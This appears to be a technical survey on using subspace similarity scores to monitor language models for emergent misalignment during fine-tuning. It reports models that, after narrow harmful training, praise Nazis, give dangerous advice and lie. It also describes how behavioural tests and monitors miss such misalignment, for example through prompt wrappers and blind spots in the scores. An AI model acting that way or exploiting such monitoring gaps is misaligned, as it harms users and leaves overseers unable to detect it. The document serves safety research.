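# Subspace similarity scores as training-time monitors of misaligned learning

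## Emergent misalignment and what a training-time monitor has to do

After training a large language model on general text, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of example conversations until it takes on a particular task or manner. Fine-tuning can also teach the model things that nobody intended. A training-time monitor is a measurement that developers repeat during training to notice such changes before anyone uses the model. Subspace similarity scores are one candidate. They measure how alike two sets of a network's internal signals are, or two changes to its weights. The usual ones are canonical correlation analysis, centred kernel alignment, Procrustes distance and principal-angle overlap. It is an open question whether tracking such a score through a training run can reliably show that a model is learning to misbehave. Emergent misalignment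 is the natural place to test this because researchers can produce the misbehaviour on demand.

### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant's reply contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

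To measure this, the experimenters had a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excludes gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports misalignment rates of 20% on 8 selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Because the rate depends so much on the questions, it is hard to interpret without knowing which ones were asked.

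The experiment included two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, the educational control, kept the insecure replies word for word but had the user request them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the educational control contains the same insecure code, the code alone cannot explain the broad misalignment. The experimenters guessed that it matters whether the replies imply a malicious author.

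That second control, the educational data, can also cause misalignment that the standard questions miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the later GPT-4.1 on this data and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they wrapped the same questions in a sentence about preparing class materials, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3% with the wrapped questions.

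The main effect has been reproduced in other models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and also got it by training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on insecure code lowered GPT-4.1's mean alignment score from 93.3 to 41.9, while the score after training on secure code was 93.6. Insecure code lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 from 88.8 to 53.5, and secure code lowered it by about five points.

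In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the educational data produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%) than the insecure data (1.8 to 5.2%). In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. A few dozen safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against a second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the team evened out the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. This matters for matched benign controls, which are training runs identical to a harmful one except that their completions are harmless, because a difference in length alone can be mistaken for a difference in values.

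### Training loss and behavioural tests

Every training run already produces a training loss, a running measure of how badly the model predicts the example replies. The loss falls as the model gets better at imitating those replies, whether or not they are harmful.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well the training loss alone can detect emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model at that moment) every 10 steps, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. A predictor that used only the loss missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 15.9% of the safe ones. The 47.0% figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 32% to 66%, because the 468 checkpoints come from only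 36 runs. Even at 32%, the predictor would miss too many dangerous checkpoints to be a usable alarm.

Loss is still informative, though. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked only at harmful runs and found that lower loss usually went with more misalignment. In one series on risky financial advice, the correlation between loss and alignment score reached 0.84. So loss is a fair guide to how well a model has learned harmful behavior, but only if the training is already known to be harmful, which a monitor can't assume.

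The direct alternative is to question the model at every checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues did this to obtain their labels, asking 72 questions per checkpoint and collecting one answer to each, with two judge calls per answer. With 13 checkpoints, a training run on 1,000 examples required 936 answers and 1,872 judge calls. The measurement is still coarse. If the true rate of bad answers is 6%, the standard error from simple sampling of 72 answers is about 2.8 percentage points. A checkpoint's label changes from safe to dangerous at the fifth bad answer.

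Sampling more answers to the same questions helps only to a limited extent. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 24 standard questions and still saw differences of 16 to 17 points between runs, in the opposite direction from what the loss would predict. With more than 200 questions, the differences shrank to between 2 and 5 points. They built a set of 1,414 questions for this purpose, and running it once with 50 answers per question requires generating 70,700 answers. Reading a model's internal signals takes far less compute, since the model only has to process a fixed set of prompts without generating replies.

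A behavioural test can also miss misalignment if it uses the wrong questions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, and GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% misaligned answers on the standard questions even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When told to format the answer as a Python string, the same models reached 25.0%. Rao and colleagues got no strong signal from StrongReject, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, because emergent misalignment shows up in bad answers to innocent questions. Wang and colleagues found that an internal feature they associate with toxic characters became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their behavioural score was still 0%. This is the main reason to hope that an internal monitor could give early warning as well as use little compute.

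### What the monitor reads

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations, one for each neuron. A monitor runs the same n prompts, called monitoring prompts, through every checkpoint and records one layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. These form an activation matrix with n rows, one for each prompt, and p columns, one for each neuron. Nghiem and colleagues used 115 prompts on models with 3,584 or 4,096 neurons at the chosen layer, so a typical matrix would be 115 by 4,096. The change in these activations since training began is the model's drift.

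One can also look at the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weight update is the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights. In most experiments on emergent misalignment it has a special form, because the experimenters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W₀, of size d by m, and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, of size d by r, and A, of size r by m. The layer then computes with

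W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where α is a constant that sets the scale of the update. B starts at zero, so the update is exactly zero at the first step and everything in it comes from the fine-tuning data. The number r is the rank of the adapter and is usually small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, r = 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Checkpoints are then small enough to save often. For GPT-3, with r = 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer, Hu and colleagues cut checkpoint size from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

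Activation matrices and weight updates are both too large to compare entry by entry, and most of their entries carry little information. Singular value decomposition finds the few directions that carry most of it. It factors any matrix M as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are orthogonal directions in neuron space, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which measure the extent of the data along each direction, largest first. U holds each prompt's relative position along these directions. Subtracting each column's mean first makes the directions in V the principal components of the data. Each squared singular value, divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, is then the share of the variance along its direction.

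In a made-up example with two neurons, four prompts produce the activations (4, 2), (−4, −2), (−1, 2) and (1, −2). Plotted as points, they form a slanted cross with one long arm and one short arm. The first principal component runs along the long arm, in the direction (2, 1), and the second runs along the short arm. The squared singular values are 40 and 10, so the first component holds 80% of the variance. Keeping only that component reduces the plane to a line through the origin.

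The line is a subspace, the set of all combinations of the kept directions. Its rank, k, is the number of those directions, which is one here. With k = 2 in a larger space, the subspace would be a plane. Nadaf keeps the top 4 of 5,120 directions.

Such a drastic cut can be reasonable because fine-tuning tends to move activations in few directions. Nghiem and colleagues averaged the drift over prompts at the end of each calibration run and found that a single component held between 37% and 78% of the variance, depending on the model. Random drift of the same size produced at most 13% to 24%. Five components held at least 96.9%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because there were only 12 runs per model, and so at most 12 directions to find.

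### The decision and its errors

At each checkpoint, the monitor compares the current activation matrix or weight update with a reference and returns a score. The reference may be the starting model, or a subspace or direction fixed beforehand. If the score crosses a chosen threshold, the developers either stop the run or put the checkpoint through a behavioural test. They can tolerate more false alarms if the response is a test, because an unnecessary test uses some computing time, whereas stopping unnecessarily may lose the run.

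At a given threshold, the monitor's false negative rate is the share of dangerous checkpoints it does not flag, and its false positive rate is the share of safe checkpoints it flags. In the loss experiment above, the predictor missed 102 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, a false negative rate of 47.0%, and flagged 40 of the 251 safe ones, a false positive rate of 15.9%.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off. The curve plots the share of dangerous checkpoints caught against the share of safe ones flagged at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that the monitor rates a randomly drawn dangerous checkpoint as more dangerous than a randomly drawn safe one (ties count half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Loss alone reached an AUROC of 0.763.

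A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss dangerous checkpoints. In one of the control experiments by Nghiem and colleagues, a version of their monitor ranked one Qwen model's checkpoints with an AUROC of 0.993 but missed all eight dangerous checkpoints, because every score fell on the safe side of a threshold set on other data.

Lead time measures how early the alarm comes, which none of these numbers do. It is the training step at which behavioural tests first show misbehaviour minus the step at which the alarm first fires, so a positive value means advance warning. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, it can't be measured more finely than 10 steps. An alarm that fires 10 steps before the model crosses the 6% line has a positive lead time but counts as a false positive, even though it is the warning a developer would want. It is therefore worth checking whether a run that raised a false alarm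 later misbehaved.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The monitor detected misalignment" can mean that the model changed, that it changed in a way related to safety, or that it became misaligned, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Comparing two matrices is enough to show that a model changed, but that is very little evidence of danger, since all successful fine-tuning changes the model. Nghiem and colleagues missed half of the dangerous checkpoints when they tried to predict danger from the overall size of the LoRA update. Abrupt change is no better a sign. Rao and colleagues saw the path of the adapter's weights turn sharply around step 200 of their first, risky phase. They saw no such turn in the later phases, although the share of misaligned answers dropped steeply as soon as the first safe phase began.

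To show that a change relates to safety, one needs a reference whose meaning is known, such as a direction in activation space along which harmless and harmful behaviour differ. A model can drift along such a direction and still behave well. Nghiem and colleagues measured drift along seven such directions while fine-tuning models on either reckless or sensible accounts of extreme sports. In Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, the sensible accounts caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the model trained on them gave no misaligned answers, compared with 22.2% for the model trained on the reckless ones. Two other LLaMA runs ended at nearly the same point on an axis that weighs harmlessness and helpfulness most heavily, yet one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%.

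Misalignment is defined by what a model does, so only the model's answers can show whether it became misaligned. They show this only for the questions asked, as the class-materials and Python-string prompts demonstrate. Some alarms are therefore hard to classify. If the toxic-character feature of Wang and colleagues rises while the behavioural score stays at zero, the monitor may be wrong, or it may have detected misbehaviour that the 44 test prompts did not bring out.

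The similarity scores alone can show only that the model changed, because they measure whether two activation matrices have grown less alike. Whether the change is relevant to safety depends on what one compares and with which reference. Showing that it amounts to misalignment requires a behavioural test.

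## How the similarity scores are computed

Each score takes two matrices and returns one number. For activations, let X be the reference's activation matrix and Y the checkpoint's. Both cover the same p neurons and the same n monitoring prompts in the same order. Nearly every score begins by subtracting each column's mean, which leaves only the differences between prompts. The Frobenius norm of a matrix M, written ‖M‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its square also equals the sum of the squared singular values of M.

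The scores differ mainly in which parts of the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ they use. CCA uses only U (the prompts' relative positions), while CKA and Procrustes distance also use Σ (the singular values). Subspace overlap between principal components uses V (the directions in neuron space), and uses Σ only to choose which directions to keep.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis in 1936 as a general statistical method. Applied to activations, it looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that rise and fall together over the prompts as closely as possible. The first canonical correlation is

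ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all w and v,

where w and v are lists of p weights, and Xw and Yv are the two weighted sums, with one value for each prompt. The second correlation, ρ₂, belongs to the best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair. Continuing in this way gives up to p correlations between 0 and 1, in descending order.

The canonical correlations can be computed without searching for the weights. The first step is to find an orthonormal basis for the columns of each matrix, which is a set of perpendicular unit vectors whose combinations include all the columns. The matrices U_X and U_Y from the singular value decomposition are such bases. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of U_XᵀU_Y, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain in an appendix to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

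Two ways of averaging them are common:

mean correlation = (1/p) Σ ρᵢ

mean squared correlation = (1/p) Σ ρᵢ² = ‖U_YᵀU_X‖² / p

If the correlations are 1 and 0.5, their mean is 0.75 and the mean of their squares is 0.625, so an alarm threshold chosen for one average does not suit the other.

Since Σ has dropped out, CCA gives every direction equal weight, however strongly a model uses it, so a component with 90% of the variance counts as much as one with 0.01%. CCA also can't distinguish between matrices when there are more neurons than prompts, because almost any two then score 1.

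### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Two later variants try to stop unimportant directions from counting as much as important ones. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with three imaginary subspaces. A has 50 dimensions. B contains those 50 plus 150 that are only noise, while C contains those 50 plus 150 that are useful. CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 and no others whether A is compared with B or C, although A captures everything that matters in B and only part of what matters in C.

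Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first applies the singular value decomposition to each matrix and keeps the top directions, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance. It then runs ordinary CCA on the reduced matrices and takes the mean correlation.

The 99% rule has two versions. In their appendix, Raghu and colleagues apply it to the sum of the singular values, while a rule based on variance applies it to the sum of their squares. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, the first two make up 93% of the sum but 99.1% of the sum of squares, so the appendix's rule keeps all three directions and the variance rule drops the third. Two programs that both compute SVCCA can therefore compare different subspaces.

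Raghu and colleagues designed SVCCA to study how networks learn, a purpose closer to monitoring than that of most of these scores. They trained image classifiers and compared every layer, throughout training, with the layers of the finished network. Layers near the input generally settled first. A live monitor can't use this procedure directly because the finished network doesn't exist yet.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, made the same kind of comparison for image classifiers and small recurrent language models. Many canonical correlations with the final network were still changing after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 that had settled least soon became uncorrelated with their earlier state. Morcos and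 colleagues concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise, and that a plain average of the correlations gives them too much weight.

Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA or PWCCA, weights each correlation by how much of the original activations it accounts for:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum Xw scaled to unit length, xⱼ is the j-th column of X, and ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is their dot product. The weights come from X alone, so swapping X and Y can change the result.

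This asymmetry can matter a great deal for a monitor. In a made-up example, the starting model has two components, each on its own neuron, with singular values 10 and 1. Training leaves the first unchanged and replaces the second with a new, uncorrelated component with singular value 10. The canonical correlations are then 1 and 0. With weights from the starting model, PWCCA is 10/11, or 0.91, which looks like a minor change. With weights from the checkpoint, it is 10/20, or 0.5. Weights from the checkpoint are therefore the better choice for detecting new components.

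### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment measures how similar every prompt is to every other prompt within each model, then compares the two models' sets of similarities. It does not match neurons or directions between the models. In the linear version, the similarity of two prompts is the dot product of their activations, and the n × n matrix XXᵀ holds all these values.

In the earlier example of the slanted cross, the four prompts have activations (4, 2), (−4, −2), (−1, 2) and (1, −2). The first prompt has a similarity of 20 with itself, −20 with the second, and 0 with the other two. Rotating the whole cross about the origin changes every activation but none of the sixteen entries in the table.

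Linear CKA treats the two tables as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. This simplifies to

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

which runs from 0 to 1. Writing it in terms of singular vectors shows its relation to CCA. Let λᵢ be the squared singular values of X, with left singular vectors uᵢ, and let μⱼ and zⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, zⱼ⟩² / (√(Σ λᵢ²) √(Σ μⱼ²)).

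The mean squared canonical correlation is the same double sum without the factors λᵢ and μⱼ, divided by p. CKA is therefore a version of CCA that weights each pair of directions in proportion to the variance along both.

Statisticians have known the formula since 1976 as the RV coefficient, and machine-learning researchers were using a related measure, kernel alignment, by 2002. Kornblith and colleagues applied the formula to network activations in 2019 to match layers across networks. They also tried a nonlinear version, in which similarity decreases with the distance between two prompts' activations, and got similar results in most experiments.

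In their main test, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, while the versions of CCA, including SVCCA and PWCCA, did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time.

This result helped make CKA popular, but it is weaker support for using CKA on language models than it appears. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers trained to translate English into German. Current language models are also transformers. CCA, using the mean squared correlation, found the right layer in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on which of four places in the layer they read the activations from. Linear CKA found it in 74% to 96% of cases and did worse than CCA at three of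 the four places. A monitor also doesn't need to identify layers, because the layer it reads is already known.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance answers a more literal question: if one rotates X to fit Y as well as possible, how much difference remains? "Rotation" here includes reflections and any reordering of the neurons. The squared distance is

min ‖XQ − Y‖², over all p by p matrices Q with QᵀQ = I,

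where I is the identity matrix and the condition on Q makes it a rotation in this broad sense. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the trace of YᵀXQ, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only that last term depends on Q. To make it as large as possible, one factors XᵀY by singular value decomposition into LSRᵀ and sets Q = LRᵀ. The trace then equals the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, called the nuclear norm and written ‖XᵀY‖∗. So the squared distance is

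‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

The score needs no iterative fitting, only the singular values of one matrix.

*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out that this raw distance grows when the activations grow. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) centres both matrices and divides each by its Frobenius norm before computing the distance, so the squared distance lies between 0, for matrices that match after rotation, and 2. The paper describes the distance as a classical measure that researchers on network similarity had mostly overlooked. Kornblith and colleagues had put it in an appendix, where they mention an earlier use of the same rotation to align word representations from different languages.

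*Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) lists Procrustes distance among the measures that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two sets of activations is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This is convenient for following a training run, because the distances between successive checkpoints must add up to at least the distance from the starting model to the latest checkpoint. If the sum is much larger, the activations have taken an indirect path or reversed some of their earlier changes. This comparison requires the distance itself, because squared distances, which Ding and colleagues use as their score, can violate the inequality. For three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squares of the two steps add up to 2, but the square of the whole distance is 4.

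### Principal angles and subspace overlap

The French mathematician Camille Jordan described the angles between subspaces in 1875. Take two subspaces of rank k in a space of d dimensions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to the k-th. To compute them, one puts an orthonormal basis of each subspace into the columns of two d by k matrices, Q₁ and Q₂. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles θ₁ to θₖ. Subspace overlap is the mean of their squares:

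overlap = (1/k) Σ cos²θᵢ = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / k.

It is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A floor and a ramp rising at 60 degrees share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The squared cosines are 1 and 0.25, and the overlap is their average, 0.625. Two randomly chosen planes in three dimensions have a slightly higher average overlap, 0.667. In general, the average overlap of two random subspaces of rank k in d dimensions is k/d. For two planes in a layer of 4,096 neurons, that is about 0.0005, so an overlap of 0.05 would be about a hundred times the average for random planes.

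The calculation is the same as for CCA, where the mean squared canonical correlation is the overlap between two subspaces of prompt space, which has one dimension for each prompt. A monitor can also compare subspaces of neuron space by taking the first k columns of V_X and V_Y as Q₁ and Q₂. This comparison shows whether the activations vary along the same combinations of neurons, and it does not require the same prompts for both sets of activations.

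Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, used this freedom to compare the activations that harmless and harmful prompts produce in the same model, with 5,000 prompts in each set. Their score, Mode Subspace Overlap, does not fix k in advance. One chooses an energy threshold η, such as 0.9, and keeps the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values make up at least that share of the total. The two matrices may then keep different numbers of directions, k₁ and k₂, and the score is

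MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The score's chance value is max(k₁, k₂)/d for subspaces of ranks k₁ and k₂ in d dimensions. Because the score is divided by the smaller rank, it can reach 1 even when most of the larger subspace has no counterpart in the smaller one. For example, if the checkpoint keeps one direction and that direction lies anywhere inside a reference subspace of rank 50, the score is 1, although 49 of the reference's directions are unmatched. Reports of the score should therefore include both ranks and the chance value.

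### Comparing weight updates

Subspace overlap can also be computed for weight updates. An update's right singular vectors span the subspace of input directions it responds to, and its left singular vectors span the subspace of output directions it can change. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the left singular vectors. Two updates can overlap completely in one of these subspaces and not at all in the other, so it is important to state which one a score refers to.

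With LoRA it is tempting to compare the small matrices A and B directly, but their entries are not unique. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) gives the reason in one line. For any invertible r by r matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A),

so very different pairs of matrices can produce exactly the same update. Here the broad invariance of CCA is just what one needs. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) applies the mean squared correlation to the LoRA matrices for this reason, and the formula is the same as for subspace overlap: ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² divided by the smaller rank. Alternatively, one can multiply B by A and decompose the product, which removes the ambiguity altogether. Since B starts at zero, neither method has anything to compare at the first step.

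Hu and colleagues used such a score in 2021 to find out what rank an adapter needs. They found that adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 had a shared one-dimensional subspace with a similarity above 0.5, which helped explain why a rank-1 adapter performed so well.

Abdali and Cameron (2026), in *JIVEAdapter*, measured the overlap between the main directions of the training gradients to choose which earlier task's adapter to reuse on a new task. Their results are a reason not to read much into the absolute value of the overlap, which stayed near 0.2 in both of their collections of tasks. Reuse worked about as well as training a new adapter in the collection made up of different genres of text (89.33 against 89.36), but fell well short in the other, a mixed set of language tasks (70.62 against 81.82).

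Subspace overlap also ignores sign. *Mostly Reading* (2026) distinguishes it from the cosine between two updates, which multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by both norms. Overlap measures whether two updates use the same directions, while the cosine also depends on whether they move the weights the same way along those directions. An update ΔW and its reverse, −ΔW, have an overlap of 1 and a cosine of −1. This is a serious limitation for a safety monitor because, if the reference is the update that first trained a model to be harmless, a run that strengthens that training and a run that undoes it can have the same overlap with the reference. Computing the cosine as well distinguishes the two runs and takes almost no extra computation.

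Each row and column of a weight matrix belongs to a particular neuron, and the cosine between weight updates keeps that information. One could also compute CKA or Procrustes distance on the updates, but both would lose it because they ignore rotations.

### A worked example

A made-up example with three neurons shows how much the scores can differ on the same activations. Suppose the reference and the checkpoint have the same singular vectors, but training has changed the singular values from (1, 1, 1) in the reference to (10, 3, 1) in the checkpoint.

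For CCA, U_X and U_Y are equal, so U_XᵀU_Y is the identity matrix and all three canonical correlations are 1, which gives a score of 1.0. SVCCA and PWCCA also give 1.0, since dropping or reweighting correlations that all equal 1 does not change their average.

For linear CKA, the squared singular values are (1, 1, 1) and (100, 9, 1). Because the singular vectors match, only three terms of the double sum are nonzero, and they add to 110. The denominator is √3 × √(100² + 9² + 1²), or about 173.9. The score is 110/173.9, or about 0.63.

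Procrustes distance uses the norms of the two matrices, which are √3 and √110, and the singular values of XᵀY, which are 10, 3 and 1 and sum to 14. Dividing this sum by both norms gives 14/(1.732 × 10.488), or 0.771. The squared distance after normalising is 2 − 2 × 0.771, or 0.46.

By CCA, therefore, the two sets of activations are equivalent, while the other two scores show a substantial change. Mode Subspace Overlap agrees with CCA and returns 1. With η = 0.9, it keeps one direction of the checkpoint, which has 91% of the variance, and all three directions of the reference. The chance value here is also 1, because three directions fill a space of three neurons.

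Wang and colleagues found roughly this kind of change in a feature that the model already had, which they associate with toxic characters. The feature became more active during harmful training. If emergent misalignment works largely by strengthening what is already there, plain CCA is the wrong tool for detecting it. CKA and Procrustes distance can detect it, but their sensitivity depends on the size of the component that changes. The largest component supplies 100 of the 110 in CKA's numerator and 10 of the 14 in the Procrustes sum, so a change confined to small components affects CKA less than Procrustes distance.

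### What the scores ignore between two checkpoints

Researchers developed or adopted these measures to study learning and to compare networks, not to serve as safety alarms. If two networks start from different random weights, neuron 7 in one has nothing to do with neuron 7 in the other, so a useful score for comparing them has to ignore how the neurons are numbered. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists what each measure ignores. The table below follows that paper except in the last row, which follows from the definition of overlap. A constant shift means adding the same vector to every prompt's activations.

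| Score | Used on | Changes that leave it the same | Range (value for identical matrices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Activations, LoRA matrices | Any invertible linear map of the neurons; constant shift | 0 to 1 (1) |
| SVCCA | Activations | Rotation; uniform scaling; constant shift | 0 to 1 (1) |
| PWCCA | Activations | Uniform scaling; constant shift | 0 to 1 (1) |
| Linear CKA | Activations | Rotation; uniform scaling; constant shift | 0 to 1 (1) |
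| Procrustes distance, raw | Activations | Rotation | 0 upwards (0) |
| Squared Procrustes distance, centred and normalised | Activations | Rotation; uniform scaling; constant shift | 0 to 2 (0) |
| Subspace overlap and MSO on principal directions | Activations, weight updates | Uniform scaling; reversal of sign; resizing of components that keeps the same directions | 0 to 1 (1) |

The neurons in two checkpoints of one run already correspond. Neuron 7 at step 10 is still neuron 7 at step 200, and it feeds into the same weights in the next layer. A score that ignores rotations therefore discards real changes. Klabunde and colleagues similarly argue that it makes no sense to treat rotated versions of a representation as equivalent when its axes have fixed meanings, as in word representations where one axis runs from "bright" to "dark".

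Extending the worked example shows how large the loss may be. Suppose each of the three components sits on its own neuron, and the checkpoint also swaps the activations of the first two neurons. CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance do not change, but the plain squared Euclidean distance ‖X − Y‖², computed on the normalised matrices without rotation, rises from 0.46 to 1.89. Unless the next layer has changed to match, it now receives the wrong signal on two of its three inputs.

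Under LoRA, the next layer often cannot compensate for a rotation, because its adapter can only add an update of rank at most r. Undoing a rotation within a single plane takes an update of rank 2 at most, but undoing a general rotation of 4,096 neurons can take an update of rank 4,096, which an adapter with r = 16 cannot make. A large rotation during a LoRA run is therefore likely to affect what the model does.

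CCA's wider invariance, to any invertible linear map, has a similar justification and a similar weakness. Raghu and colleagues argued that a linear layer can reverse any such map of its inputs, so the map need not alter what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training depends on scale, since gradient descent learns first along the directions with the most variance. They also observed that networks with different starting weights develop similar large principal components, which suggests that their sizes carry information. The case for keeping the sizes is even stronger when the score compares checkpoints, because the monitor must detect whether the next layer actually reversed the map, and a score that is invariant to the map cannot show this.

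Centring may lose more relevant information than any other step. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activations of every prompt, the centred matrices before and after are identical. CCA and CKA then give perfect similarity and centred Procrustes distance is zero, however long the vector is. Nghiem and colleagues tracked this average shift by averaging the drift over prompts and measuring it along directions such as harmlessness. A monitor that uses the centred scores should record the average shift separately.

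The simplest alternative is to skip both centring and rotation and compute the Euclidean distance ‖X − Y‖ directly. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* calls this distance naive, which is fair for unrelated networks. But the neurons of two checkpoints already correspond one to one, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) treats one-to-one matching as the most stringent notion of similarity. Procrustes distance is still worth computing as well. If the Euclidean distance is large and the uncentred Procrustes distance is small, the activations have mostly rotated. If the two are about equal, rotation explains little of the change.

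## Choosing what to compare and with which reference

Before computing a score, developers have to decide whether to compare weights or activations, and what reference to use. The simplest reference is the starting model, which is always available. Comparing activations with the starting model's reveals only drift, which harmless fine-tuning also causes. A weight update is already the difference from the starting model, so developers have to compare it with another update or a subspace instead.

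One possible reference is a safety subspace, the few directions in which earlier safety training changed the model. It is useful only if harmful training changes the model within that subspace more than harmless training does. Another possible reference is a model already known to be misaligned, or a direction extracted from one, which helps only if other harmful runs change a model in a similar way. Experiments can test whether these conditions hold.

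### Safety subspaces in the weights

Ponkshe and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested the first assumption on five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model has a base version, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights gives the alignment update, whose top k singular directions form the candidate safety subspace. Because alignment training also teaches general helpfulness, the team made a narrower candidate by fine-tuning base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with harm labels.

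They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-tuned models further, changing all the weights. The useful task was 20,000 maths problems from MetaMathQA, and the harmful one was 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. For each resulting update Δ, they computed the share of its energy that lies inside the safety subspace:

energy kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

where P is the projection onto the subspace. If harmful training worked mainly by changing the safety directions, harmful updates would keep more energy than useful ones. They did not. For both tasks, the energy kept rose in proportion to the number of directions, just as it did for random subspaces, so a monitor could not use it to tell the tasks apart.

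The alignment directions did have an unusual influence on behaviour. The team added only the projected part of each update to the aligned model. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and harmfulness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table below, calculated from their scores, shows how much of fine-tuning's full effect remained when they kept a quarter of the directions. The random directions come from a random matrix of the same size.

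| Model | Gain in accuracy, alignment directions | Gain in accuracy, random directions | Rise in harm, alignment directions | Rise in harm, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |

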